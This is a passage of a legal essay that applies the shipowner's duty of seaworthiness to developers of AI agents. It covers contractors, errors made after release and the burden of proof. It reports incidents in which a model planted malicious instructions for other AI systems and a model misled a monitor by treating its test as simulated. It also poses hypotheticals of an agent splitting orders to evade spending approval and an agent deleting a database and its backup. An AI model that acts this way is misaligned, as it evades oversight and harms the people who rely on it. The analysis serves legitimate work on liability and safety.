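Starting the duty earlier could make tests less realistic. Irregular and AISI say that internet access can help testers see what a real attacker could do with a model. Semafor reports that Irregular cut off all internet access after the incidents, until it had a new process for containing models. A duty of due diligence would still permit tests with internet access, but the tester would have to justify the access and monitor how the model used it.

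### The rest of the supply chain

Many parties besides the developer help to make an agent fit. Data firms supply people who label examples or rate a model's answers, and red teams try to make the model misbehave. Cloud companies provide the computers. Some developers start from a base model that another company trained, and many agents use connectors, software that lets an agent work with other programs such as email. The developer's own AI systems also write much of its code and do some of its research.

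A frontier developer has less claim than a carrier to the limit that protects carriers from liability for a shipbuilder's work. A carrier often buys a finished ship, but a frontier developer usually builds its own model and decides what goes into it from the start.

A developer might object that a data firm finishes its labels before the model exists, so there is nothing yet to enter the developer's orbit. Accepting this objection would excuse a great deal of careless work merely because it was done early. It makes more sense to start the orbit when the developer begins to assemble the model, because the developer directs the building from then on. This would go further than the shipping cases, in which even an owner who helped to design the ship did not answer for the builder's workmen, so a legislature that wanted this result should state it explicitly.

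The table applies the carrier's tests on that assumption. Its results are inferences from the shipping cases, and the last column assumes that somebody did the work badly and that harm followed.

| Who helps | Is the work done for the developer? | Is it within the developer's orbit? | Could an inspection reveal a mistake? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and human-feedback firms | Yes, to the developer's instructions | Yes, once the developer starts assembling the model | Often, by checking samples | The developer is liable for negligent work, including a subcontractor's |
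| Red teams and evaluators that the developer hires | Yes, because testing is part of preparing the agent | Yes | Partly: gaps in coverage are easier to see than a missed fault | The developer is liable |
| Operators of test environments | Yes, when they test the developer's model for it | Yes, during the test | Usually, by checking the set-up first | The developer is liable, if the duty covers testing |
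| Government evaluators | Usually not, because they have a public function | Doubtful | Partly, if they share their methods | The developer is liable only for its own part, such as supplying a model without safeguards |
| Cloud hosts | Not for a standard service; yes for special security work | Only the special work | Settings, yes; the host's internal faults, rarely | The developer is liable for the special work and has an arguable defence for the standard service |
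| Suppliers of base models | Not if they built the model for anyone to use | Only after the developer takes it over | Partly | The developer is liable for a poor inspection, not for the supplier's earlier negligence |
| Suppliers of tool connectors | Not if the connector is standard; yes if made to order | Once the developer builds it into the agent, or from the order if made for it | Often, by testing the agent with it | The developer is liable for choosing, checking and installing it badly, and for negligence in work it ordered |
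| The developer's own AI systems | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, if an independent check is available | Unclear, because an AI system cannot be negligent in law |

Contracts may affect some of these answers. The *Happy Ranger*'s owner was not liable for the builder's mistakes before delivery, partly because the contract left the builder in control. Anthropic's new conditions give it more control over outside testers, which would strengthen the argument that their work is within its orbit. But a developer should not be able to avoid liability by setting no conditions, because the testers would still be doing its work.

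### Public data, borrowed models and users

Developers train models on large amounts of text scraped from public websites. The people who wrote that text were not preparing an AI agent, so their mistakes are not the developer's negligence. But the people who choose and filter the text for the developer are doing the developer's work, so the developer would answer for them.

The Court of Appeal held in *The Kapitan Sakharov* that a carrier need not check a sealed container unless it has some warning. A developer has a weaker excuse for leaving scraped text unexamined, because it can search the text and is making it part of its own product. Its position seems closer to that of a buyer taking over a ship, who owes a skilled inspection. A developer could not read all the text, but a careful one would look for known dangers. In AISI's incident, one agent tried to plant malicious instructions where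 it thought other AI systems might act on them. Developers can now foresee that kind of contamination, although they will not be able to discover every example.

An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company that builds an agent on another firm's open-weight model is much like a buyer of a second-hand ship. It did not choose the people who trained the model and could not have supervised them, so it should not answer for their negligence. It would have to examine the model with skill before release, and could not assume that the original developer had run a safety test unless there was some record of it. Any changes it made through further training would be its own work, so it would answer for them.

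Inspecting a finished model reveals much less than inspecting a ship. Anthropic built Mythos 5 and had full access to the training records, but still could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning it found in the model. Its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour as severe as what happened. A company that downloads a model would usually know even less about it, so more of the model's faults would count as latent. A victim could then be worse off if the company behind the agent had downloaded its model than if it had trained its own. A duty on the original developer would help protect such victims, but only if the developer remained responsible after later changes to the model.

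Users also supply material, including documents, instructions and passwords. They are responsible for preparing it, just as a shipper is responsible for packing a container. If an accountant carelessly gives an agent the wrong ledger, the developer is not responsible for that carelessness. But users will predictably upload muddled files, and sometimes files containing hostile instructions. If common problems like these always cause an agent to do serious damage, the agent may be unfit for the use its developer offers. If a developer later trains a new model on its users' conversations, it should inspect them as it would scraped text, because they become part of the model.

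### When an AI system does the checking

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts for similar behaviour. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found this set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Claude found no further incidents as serious.

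If Anthropic had hired a firm for the first search and the firm had carelessly left out the same transcripts, a fitness duty would make Anthropic liable for any resulting harm. When an AI system leaves them out, English law probably recognises no wrong by the system. A fitness duty that covered only negligence by "anyone" the developer used might therefore not apply, even though the victim would have suffered the same harm.

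An ordinary negligence claim would probably treat the system as a tool and ask whether people chose, instructed and checked it carefully. That closely resembles the test of careful selection and supervision that the House of Lords rejected in *The Muncaster Castle*. This approach would also let a developer reduce its liability by replacing a contractor with a model, even if the model did the work no better.

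Lord Radcliffe's approach, which looks at the work rather than who did it, offers a better answer. A court could ask whether the omission would have been negligent if a competent person had made it. If so, the developer would be liable. Otherwise, the fault would not be due to anyone's negligence. The duty would stop short of strict liability, because an AI system's mistake would not be enough by itself to make the developer liable.

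The comparison with a person is hard to apply to work that people could not do. No team could read 9.2 million transcripts with equal attention, so a single missed incident would not prove carelessness. At that scale, a court would do better to compare the whole process, including any sampling by people and any second system, with what a prudent developer would have used. A legislature would need to provide for this expressly, because in the shipping cases the court could always judge a human being's conduct.

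An AI system may not provide an independent check on another AI system. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer that relied on such a monitor without testing it against misleading reasoning would struggle to show that it had been diligent.

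Adding people does not always solve the problem. Anthropic's automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed training exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and some of the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. The duty would apply easily there, because a court could assess the reviewers' decisions.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Such outsiders are called embedded evaluators, and Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

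OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. Apollo may also explain publicly what limits applied to its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

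Altman had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme but thinks it falls short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree.

Whether a developer must answer for embedded evaluators' work depends more on whose job they are doing than on where they sit or how much they can see. Being close to the developer does not make their work the developer's. The *Happy Ranger*'s future owner was also close to the shipyard's work, but was not responsible for it.

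An evaluator that chooses its own questions and reports to the public is doing its own work. If it carelessly overlooks a danger, the developer should not be liable merely for giving the evaluator access. The comparison with bank examiners only partly supports this, because bank examiners usually act for a public authority, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed terms with them.

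A developer should have to answer for an outside evaluator's work if it relies on that work in place of its own safety work. Suppose OpenAI decided not to test an agent for deception because Transluce was reviewing that area, and Transluce carelessly missed an obvious gap. OpenAI would have left part of its own preparation to Transluce, so a fitness duty should make OpenAI liable for the result. The same evaluator could therefore be independent in one task and do the developer's work in another. Whether the evaluator should also be liable to the victim is a separate question.

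This division would give developers a reason to keep doing their own tests without giving them one to control what independent evaluators investigate. It would be hard to apply where a developer had quietly relied on an evaluator's favorable opinion, so a court would need records of who had agreed to test what. If an evaluator reported a danger and the developer released the agent anyway, the developer could not claim that the defect was hidden.

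## Is a mistake an agent makes after release a defect or an error in operation?

A carrier that has sent a fit ship to sea is usually not liable to cargo owners if its crew then runs the ship aground. The nautical fault exception in the Hague Rules covers loss from the "act, neglect, or default" of the master, crew or pilot in navigating or managing the ship. An AI developer under a fitness duty would want a similar defence, arguing that its agent was fit on the day of release and that anything the agent did wrong afterwards was a mistake in operation.

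### What the exception excuses

Managing a ship includes more than steering it. The Exchequer Court of Canada, in *Maxine Footwear Co Ltd v Canadian Government Merchant Marine Ltd* (1956), described two older cases. In one, a crew in port filled a ballast tank to steady the ship but didn't notice a broken pipe, and water reached the cargo. In the other, somebody clearing a blocked pipe at sea made a hole in it. The courts excused both owners because the crews had been looking after the ships and had damaged the cargo only indirectly.

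The carrier remained liable for carelessness in looking after the cargo itself. According to the UK Supreme Court, Louis Franck, who chaired the 1923 conference session on the Rules, described the exception as compensation for that liability.

The exception was also part of the bargain over insurance, which left cargo owners to insure their goods against bad navigation. But that bargain binds only people with an interest in the contract of carriage. If a careless crew hits another ship, that ship's owner can still sue. *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* (Carey, 2023) traces liability for fault in collisions back many centuries. A stranger injured by an AI agent is more like the other ship's owner than a cargo owner, so a developer could not fairly use such an exception against that person.

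### A fire during loading

If the exception also excused carelessness in preparing the ship, it would defeat the duty to provide a fit one. *Maxine Footwear* held that the duty prevails over the exception.

In February 1942 the ship *Maurienne* was loading at Halifax for a voyage to Jamaica. Ice had blocked three of her drain pipes. The captain told the fourth officer to have them thawed, and a welder from a local firm did the job with an acetylene torch. The ship had once carried fruit, and ten inches of granulated cork lined her hull. The officers knew about the cork, but there was no evidence that anybody had told the welder. Someone smelled smoke at about 11.30 that night. By 5.30 the next morning the fire was so bad that the captain ordered the crew to sink the ship.

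The ice would only have inconvenienced the crew before it melted at sea, so the ship was fit until somebody tried to clear her drains. Three Canadian courts found for the carrier. The Exchequer Court reasoned that the carrier had finished making the ship seaworthy before the thawing began, so the carelessness with the torch was bad management of a fit ship.

The Privy Council reversed them in 1959. According to the CMI Database's summary, it held that the duty to exercise due diligence before the voyage is an "overriding obligation", and that the carrier cannot rely on the exceptions if a breach causes the loss. The duty lasted until the ship sailed, the fire made her unseaworthy before then, and the fourth officer's negligence counted as the carrier's.

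The UK Supreme Court later pointed out that the carrier would probably have escaped liability if the same thing had happened during the voyage. It also said that an act before sailing can be both bad management and a failure to make the ship fit. By the same reasoning, a developer whose engineer carelessly changed an agent's settings on the morning of its release could not excuse the change as an operating error.

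### When the navigator is a computer

In a 2023 address to the Association of Average Adjusters, Sir Nigel Teare, the judge who had tried the *Libra* case, asked what would happen if a computer made the navigator's mistake. Average adjusters work out how shipowners and cargo owners share certain losses. Splash247's *AI and automated ships pose new challenges in casualty liability* reports that he distinguished between two causes.

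Defective software would presumably make the ship unseaworthy, but the owner would be in breach only if it could and should have found the defect before the voyage. Teare agreed with another judge, Sir Richard Aikens, that a defect in purchased software may arise before the ship is under the owner's control. If the artificial intelligence had instead made an error of its own, that "might well be regarded as negligent navigation by the computer".

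The cargo owner would probably lose in both cases. Its best argument would be that the shipowner had monitored the software carelessly after acquiring it, but Teare suspected this would be hard to prove, according to The Maritime Executive's *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes?* (2023). A fitness duty on the software's developer would fill part of this gap, because a developer cannot say that its own software became defective outside its orbit of responsibility.

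The wording of the exception is also a problem for Teare's second answer. It lists the master, mariners, pilots and the carrier's servants, and a computer is none of these. *Seaworthiness and Autonomous Ships* (So and Sooksripaisarnkit, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Simon Baughen's view that a person controlling a ship from the shore could count as the equivalent of the master, so the exception would still apply. But Baughen doubted that it would cover negligence by the person who programs the voyage, because that would make the ship unseaworthy. On a fully autonomous ship, much more of the navigation depends on work that programmers did before it sailed, so by Baughen's reasoning many of the computer's mistakes would count as unfitness.

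So and Sooksripaisarnkit would keep the seaworthiness test for fully autonomous ships and have judges examine whether the algorithms were fit for the voyage. They recognise that nobody may be able to explain why a system made its decision, and would require algorithms to be transparent and explainable. That requirement would exclude much of today's AI. A court could more easily judge the system by what it does, as it judges a crew.

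Carey suggests that strict liability may be the logical solution for collisions, though a difficult one. She cites reasons from another maritime lawyer, Barış Soyer, including the expense of dividing fault among everyone involved in complex software and the possibility that a self-learning system will act in ways its designer never intended. Under strict liability, nobody would have to decide whether a mistake was a defect or an error in operation. Someone would also have to pay even when nobody had been careless, which the fitness duty would not require.

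Regulators have kept a human in charge of autonomous cargo ships. The International Maritime Organisation's code for these ships took effect in July 2026 on a voluntary basis, and a binding version should follow in 2032. The master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, found this emphasis on human control in an advanced draft hard to reconcile with the draft's definition of an autonomous ship. As a safety code, it does not settle who pays for damaged cargo, but it makes a navigating error easier to treat as a person's failure to supervise.

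### An agent is both the ship and the crew

Shipping law already distinguishes an incompetent crew from a competent crew that makes a mistake. A ship is unseaworthy if its officers have what the cases call a "disabling want of skill" or a "disabling want of knowledge". An officer who cannot read a chart makes the ship unfit, while one who reads charts well but misreads one at sea has navigated negligently.

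The distinction between a defect and an error in operation is harder to apply to an agent, because the same trained model provides both its abilities and its decisions. The developer fixed the model's parameters before release, and each later action depends on them as well as on the instructions and information the agent receives. A developer that blamed a mistake on the agent's decision would therefore be blaming something it had built.

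In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case that So and Sooksripaisarnkit discuss, judges disagreed about whether to look back to when a trading program was written. After an error on a cryptocurrency exchange, the program completed 13 trades at about 250 times the normal rate. The exchange cancelled them and argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake that the other side had known about. The trial judge looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, since the program always produced the same output from the same input. Jonathan Mance, dissenting on appeal, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The case concerned contracts, not negligence, but the trial judge's approach would trace an agent's mistake back to its development, while Mance's would give more weight to the circumstances in which it acted.

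Testers can give the same version of an agent the same instructions, information and permissions a thousand times and count how often it makes the same mistake, which nobody can do with a ship's officer. A mistake that occurs in 300 of those runs looks like a lack of skill that was there at release, while one that occurs only once looks more like a slip. No court is known to have used such a test. Even a rare slip may matter when a developer releases the agent for millions of tasks.

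### Three rules for one overspend

Suppose a factory uses an agent to buy supplies. At first, its managers let the agent place orders of up to $1,000 without approval. After three months without trouble, they raise the limit to $20,000, which the developer's software allows. One weekend the agent predicts that the price of a steel part will rise and buys $594,000 worth, when the factory needs only $50,000 worth. It splits the purchase into 30 orders of $19,800 each so that none needs approval. Under the old limit, 30 orders could not have cost more than $30,000.

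A law could treat every bad action as a defect. The overspend would then prove that the agent was unfit, and the developer would be liable unless everyone who prepared the agent had exercised due diligence. The factory would not have to show where the mistake came from, which would be hard for it to do. But the rule gives the managers little reason to take an easy precaution, such as a weekly cap on spending. It also requires the agent to be perfect, a standard shipping law has never applied to ships. If the agent had instead misread "box of 50" as a single part, and made that mistake once in a million orders, a prudent developer might still have released it.

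A narrower rule would count only tendencies the agent had at release. To apply it here, testers would rerun the released version with the $20,000 limit. If it often split orders to avoid approval, the developer should be responsible, because a prudent developer would fix that tendency before offering an agent that spends other people's money. Raising the limit let the same number of orders cost about 20 times as much, but it did not create the tendency.

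The result might change if the managers had also told the agent to keep the production line running "whatever it takes", and the agent split orders only when it had that instruction. Even then the developer might be responsible, because customers often write instructions carelessly and a purchasing agent should cope with the instructions they ordinarily write. But almost any model will do something harmful if somebody gives it strange enough instructions, so the rule has to cover only the ordinary hazards of the uses and settings that the developer offers.

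A third possibility is to pass responsibility to the deployer, since it sets the instructions and permissions. This most closely resembles the nautical fault exception, with the developer preparing the ship and the deployer commanding it. The argument has some force in this example because the managers knew the factory's budget and the developer did not. The managers could have capped the weekly total in a minute.

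But the managers chose a limit, not an agent that would evade it. If responsibility always passed to the customer, a developer could offer dangerous settings and blame anyone who used them. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, warns that human operators can become a "liability sponge" for failures of design. His example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin thinks people are bad at watching a system that nearly always works, so they cannot reliably catch its rare mistakes, even if the law depends on it.

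The reasons for the nautical fault exception also fit developers poorly. A deployer might agree to bear operating risks in return for a lower price, as cargo owners did. But if the agent had ordered too many drums of solvent, and the excess had caught fire and injured a neighbour, the neighbour would have made no such agreement. Shipowners in the 1920s could also do little to supervise a ship at sea, whereas a developer that runs an agent on its own computers can often monitor it, change it or switch it off.

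The second rule suits the fitness duty best, provided that the deployer remains liable for its own carelessness. Htin would similarly require a deployer to give its staff a realistic chance of overseeing the system and train them to handle its failures, and a developer to show that the system is technically robust. In the example, the developer would be liable for negligently releasing an agent that evades approval limits, though a court might reduce the factory's damages because its managers had set no weekly cap.

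Sometimes it will be impossible to say how much the developer and the deployer each contributed to a loss. Carey describes a rule of medieval sea law, from about 1150, for a comparable problem. If a moving ship struck one at anchor and the moving ship's crew swore that they had not done it on purpose, the two sides shared the damage equally. Dividing a loss equally between developer and deployer would be crude, but it might be better than letting each escape by blaming the other.

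### When the agent changes after release

A rule about an agent's dispositions at release works only while the agent stays the same. Developers update their models, deployers train them further on their own data, and an agent that works for months may rely on notes it made earlier.

English common law faced a similar problem with long voyages. In *Dixon v Sadler* (1839), an insurance case, Baron Parke said that a ship travelling down a river and then across the open sea could meet the requirement of seaworthiness in stages. It had to be properly manned and equipped for each stage when that stage began, so it did not need its ocean equipment on the river. In *The Vortigern* (1899), the Court of Appeal applied the same idea to fuel. A steamship carrying copra from the Philippines to Liverpool had left Colombo without enough coal to reach Suez, and the crew burned some of the cargo as fuel.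 The court held the owners liable because the ship had to be fit at the start of each stage between coaling ports.

On this model, every significant update would begin a new stage, and the developer would have to exercise due diligence again before releasing it. The developer could not rely on tests of the earlier version unless they still applied. A large increase in an agent's permissions could also begin a new stage. When the factory raised the agent's limit to $20,000, the change was like a ship leaving a river for the open sea. A developer that offers both limits should prepare the agent for both, and could have its software prompt for a weekly cap before accepting the higher limit.

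A deployer that fine-tunes the model should answer for carelessness in that work. But if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, it should be responsible for problems that ordinary use of the service causes, such as making the agent less likely to stay within spending limits, when a prudent developer would have prevented them.

At common law, as Girvin explains, a ship had to be fit when the goods came aboard and again when she sailed, but an accident in between did not breach the shipowner's promise of fitness. In *Maxine Footwear* the Privy Council refused to apply this approach to the Hague Rules. It made sense to limit an absolute promise to particular moments, but the judges thought it would be surprising if a duty to take care stopped when loading began and resumed shortly before sailing. That reasoning also supports a duty on developers to take care between updates, for example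 when customers report a dangerous fault.

The Hague Rules still end the fitness duty when the voyage begins. The Rotterdam Rules, a United Nations convention adopted in 2008, would require carriers to exercise due diligence to keep the ship seaworthy throughout the voyage, and would remove the nautical fault exception. The two changes belong together because, as Sir Norman Hill pointed out, a continuing duty would leave the exception almost worthless.

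The Rotterdam Rules are not yet in force, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. They need 20 ratifications, and CMI's *The Dossier* counted only five by May 2023, from Spain, Togo, Congo, Cameroon and Benin. Norway, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands have passed laws that would let them ratify once their main trading partners do. The exception no longer applies in some places, because the Hamburg Rules, an earlier convention with 34 ratifications, do not contain it. But most of the leading trading nations have not joined that convention either. A continuing duty therefore has some support in shipping, but much less authority than the duty before sailing.

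The practical case for a continuing duty may be stronger for AI than for ships. Htin argues that developers should have to update their models as people discover new ways for them to fail, and compares leaving a known weakness unrepaired to a carmaker failing to issue a recall. Developers can often send out a fix over the internet at a small fraction of a recall's cost. Htin also recommends adapting a US Food and Drug Administration practice for medical devices, in which a manufacturer describes its planned changes in advance, along with their risks and how it will test them. An AI developer with such a plan could update an agent quickly without deciding each time what care required.

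The duty would have to reflect how much control the developer still has. A developer that hosts an agent can replace the model for every customer, but one that has published its model for anyone to download can only issue a corrected version and a warning. If a deployer ignores a clear warning about a dangerous fault and keeps using the old version, it should bear at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm.

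A developer must also take care when it fixes an agent. The frozen drains on the *Maurienne* would have done no harm, but the attempt to clear them destroyed the ship. An update meant to remove a minor annoyance, such as an agent asking for approval too often, could make a safe agent dangerous. The developer should be liable for carelessness in that update even if it had no duty to fix the original problem.

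## Who would have to prove what?

A person harmed by an AI agent usually sees only what the agent did. The developer and its contractors hold the evidence of how carefully the developer prepared it. Cargo owners have the same difficulty with ships, and the Hague Rules reduce it by dividing the burden of proof between cargo owner and carrier.

### The order of proof in a cargo claim

The cargo owner must first prove that the ship was unseaworthy at the start of the voyage and that this caused the loss. According to the CMI Database's summary of the *Eurasian Dream* case, unseaworthiness need only be one effective cause among several. If a fire starts for an unrelated reason but spreads because the ship is unfit, the carrier can still be liable for the extra damage.

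The carrier must then prove that it and everyone it used to make the ship seaworthy exercised due diligence, or it loses the case.

The cargo owner therefore never has to prove that anyone was careless. Courts infer carelessness from the state of the ship, because "a ship should not be unseaworthy if proper care is taken". They compare this reasoning to *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen without it.

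As Sumption (2018) points out in *Volcafe Ltd and others v Compania Sud Americana De Vapores SA*, courts rarely have to decide a case on the burden of proof, because the judge can usually find some evidence to settle the facts. On the trial judge's findings, *Volcafe* was an exception. Condensation had damaged Colombian coffee in 18 of 20 containers, which the carrier's stevedores had lined with paper. The judge could not establish how many layers they had used or how thick the paper should have been.

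The UK Supreme Court held that the carrier had to disprove negligence. The claim concerned the carrier's separate duty to look after cargo, but the reason for the rule applies more widely. The party in possession of the goods may be the only one that can explain what happened to them. That party need not show exactly how the damage occurred if it proves that it took reasonable care or that any carelessness did not cause the damage.

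### An engine failure that nobody could explain

In July 1990 the *Fjord Wind* left Argentina for Europe with a cargo of soya beans. A few hours later, an alarm warned the crew of trouble with a crankpin bearing in the main engine. The ship was in the River Paraná and might have run aground if the crew had stopped the engine, so they kept it running until they could anchor. By then the crankshaft was badly damaged. Repairs would have taken months, so the cargo owners moved the beans to another ship and sued for the cost.

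The ship's crankpin bearings had failed repeatedly over the previous ten years, most recently about 17 months before the voyage. The owners had consulted the engine's builders, MAN, each time, but nobody ever found the cause.

The cargo owners could still prove that the ship had been unseaworthy. As Steamship Mutual's *Unseaworthiness And Due Diligence* (2001) explains, nothing had happened on the voyage to account for the failure. The trial judge could therefore infer a defect in the bearing or the lubricating system, without knowing which.

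The shipowners had the burden of proving that they and MAN, between them, had not overlooked any line of enquiry that competent experts could reasonably be expected to pursue. They replied that if nobody could identify the defect, nobody could say what investigation would have revealed it. That might have been a good answer if the cargo owners had needed to prove negligence, but the cargo owners did not have to show that a missed enquiry would have found the fault.

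At trial, the shipowners produced no evidence from MAN about its work and, Gard notes, did not explain why. They lost although nothing suggested that MAN's work had been poor, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2000. Lord Justice Clarke, quoted in the UK P&I Club's *Guidance for owners on issue of due diligence (case comment)*, said that the effort to find a fault must increase with the seriousness of its possible consequences. The missing evidence may not have been the only reason they lost. *Eridania Spa & Ors v. Oetker & Ors*, Casemine's summary of the appeal, adds that the owners had not followed MAN's advice to use thicker oil and install another purifier.

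Once a claimant has shown that a ship was unfit, an unexplained failure counts against the party that has the records or could have obtained them.

### An agent that deletes a database

Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database, and the agent deletes the whole database and the only backup. If the law applied the carrier's order of proof to a fitness duty, the wholesaler would have to show that the agent was unfit when the developer released it and that this caused the loss.

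The wholesaler has some of the evidence. It knows what it asked for and which permissions it gave. Its database may have recorded the commands and the account that sent them, which would help rule out an employee or an intruder. The wholesaler could also show that the developer had advertised the agent for this kind of work.

One deletion does not prove that the agent was unfit, because a fit agent can make a rare mistake. The wholesaler would do better to show that the agent's software let it delete a live database and its backup without approval. If the developer's own tests, like OpenAI's, had shown that an approval policy reduced destructive actions, the wholesaler could cite them too.

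If the court found the agent unfit, the developer would need evidence from several places:

- Its own logs should show which version ran, what instructions and files it received, and what it did. Its development records should show how it tested for destructive actions, what it found and why it chose the safeguards it did. If other customers had already reported deletions, it would also have to show a thorough investigation.
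- Its outside evaluators would have to explain what they tested, what they left out and how they graded the results. A certificate alone would do little more than the *Fjord Wind*'s owners did when they said they had consulted MAN.
- Its data contractors should be able to produce the instructions they gave the people who rated the model's answers, along with their sample checks and corrections. These would matter if, for instance, raters had rewarded the model for finishing jobs quickly without asking permission.

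If the developer can trace the deletion to one piece of work, it needs to prove diligence only in that work. Otherwise, it has to address every plausible cause.

### Gaps in the evidence

An agent's mistake may be hard to reproduce. If the agent deletes a database once in 10,000 such tasks, the parties would need about 30,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it happen again. That would make it harder for a wholesaler to prove that the agent tends to delete databases, but it would not affect a claim based on the missing approval step. Failure to reproduce the mistake would not excuse the developer either, since the *Fjord Wind*'s owners lost even though nobody reproduced or explained the failure.

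The evidence is harder to interpret when several agents work together. Suppose one developer's agent planned the job and another's carried it out. If the planning agent gave a reckless instruction because it was unfit, its developer could be liable even though the other agent sent the command. But if no log records which agent chose to delete the backup, the wholesaler may be unable to prove that either was unfit, and neither developer would have to prove anything.

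Developers could also benefit from keeping no logs. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that hosts its model can record how people use it, whereas victims of a downloadable model may struggle to prove that it was involved. Liability may therefore encourage developers to release downloadable models, which is the riskier option. Requiring developers to prove they were diligent would not solve this, because the victim must first connect the harm to the model. A legislature would need to require agents to keep a record of their actions that the customer can read.

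Developers may not want to disclose how they train their models because the methods are trade secrets, and their contractors may have promised other clients confidentiality. A court could restrict the material to lawyers and independent experts, and EU product law already provides for both disclosure orders and presumptions in the claimant's favour. But suitable experts may be scarce. Ramakrishnan observes that many people who test frontier models used to work for the companies that make them, and may still own shares, while outside evaluators depend on those companies for access. If the developer has the burden of proof, the claimant needs an expert only to challenge the developer's explanation, not to work out from scratch what went wrong.

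Some contractors will have closed by the time of trial or kept no records. The developer can protect itself by collecting the records when it accepts the work. After *Volcafe*, Xinde Marine News (2019) similarly advised carriers, in *UK Court rules on the burden of proof in cargo claims*, to record each step they take to care for a cargo.

Missing records may also call for a closer inspection. The CMI Database summarises a dispute over a broken engine bolt in which the case against the shipowner was that it should have had the whole engine opened and inspected, because the engine had no maintenance history and its surveys were overdue. By analogy, a developer that buys training data with no record of how people produced it should check more of it than usual.

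### Two proposals for AI cases

In an ordinary negligence claim, the wholesaler would have to prove that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan would make this easier with a malfunction doctrine adapted from American product liability law. It would apply when a model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or when the model violates a clear expectation of safety. The wholesaler could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

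The justification is that such behaviour is strong evidence of negligence, because the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. Deleting an entire database when asked to remove duplicates would probably violate a clear expectation of safety. The wholesaler might still face another obstacle, because negligence law gives limited protection against purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cover some of these losses.

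In the doctrine's weaker form, which Ramakrishnan mainly defends, the jury may infer negligence but does not have to. In its stronger form, the jury must find for the claimant unless the developer proves that it was probably not negligent. The stronger form is close to the carrier's rule, but it concerns only the developer's own negligence, so a developer could rebut the inference by showing that the carelessness was an outside contractor's. That defence would fail under a fitness duty, so a claimant would not need to know whose carelessness caused the malfunction.

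If negligence were easier to prove, claimants would have less reason to investigate a developer's conduct, and the public might learn less about it. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks claimants would often investigate anyway, because evidence of serious misconduct can increase damages. Several lawsuits over suicides already allege in detail that OpenAI cut short its safety testing.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) addresses an earlier stage of a negligence claim, when American courts decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care. In some states, including New York, their decision can depend on whether the particular harm was foreseeable. A developer might avoid liability at this stage by arguing that nobody could have predicted its agent's behaviour.

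Abungu would have courts treat all personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when they decide whether the developer owed a duty. The argument is that agents are opaque and unpredictable because developers chose designs that perform better over designs that are easier to understand, so developers should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence.

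The argument is less convincing where no transparent design could do the same job. The simpler models Abungu mentions, such as decision trees, could not replace a general-purpose agent. But a developer still chooses whether to release an agent it cannot predict, and what permissions to give it, so the conclusion does not depend on having a transparent substitute.

Under Abungu's proposal, the claimant would still have to prove carelessness and causation, and developers could still argue on both points that the harm was unforeseeable. The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would not help the wholesaler. If the database had held a hospital's allergy records, a patient injured because of their loss could rely on the proposal. A statute creating a fitness duty could make the proposal unnecessary by stating whom the duty protects.

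### Is this strict liability in practice?

A developer could object that nobody can prove so many people were careful, so reversing the burden would make it liable whenever its agent was unfit. Shipping insurers have made much the same complaint. Steamship Mutual thought *The Fjord Wind* arguably came close to removing the distinction between due diligence and strict liability, and noted that one appeal judge had some sympathy for the owners. Gard asks what more a shipowner can do than act responsibly and choose a good contractor, and answers "not very much".

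But the *Fjord Wind*'s owners could have called witnesses from MAN to explain its investigations, or at least explained why they had not. Carriers with better evidence can succeed. In *Margarine Verkaufsunion v. M.T. G.C. Brovig*, an American case from 1970, seawater had entered through a cracked plate and contaminated a cargo of cottonseed oil. The court attributed the crack to a latent defect that due diligence could not have discovered. The evidence included a dry-dock inspection nine months before the voyage, which would have been irrelevant under strict liability.

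A developer could similarly prove that it tested the agent on realistic databases, investigated every deletion it found and added the safeguards that competent developers were using. It could also escape liability by proving that a test it had carelessly omitted would not have revealed the problem. Developers are in some ways better placed than shipowners to prove these things, because software can record its own tests in detail.

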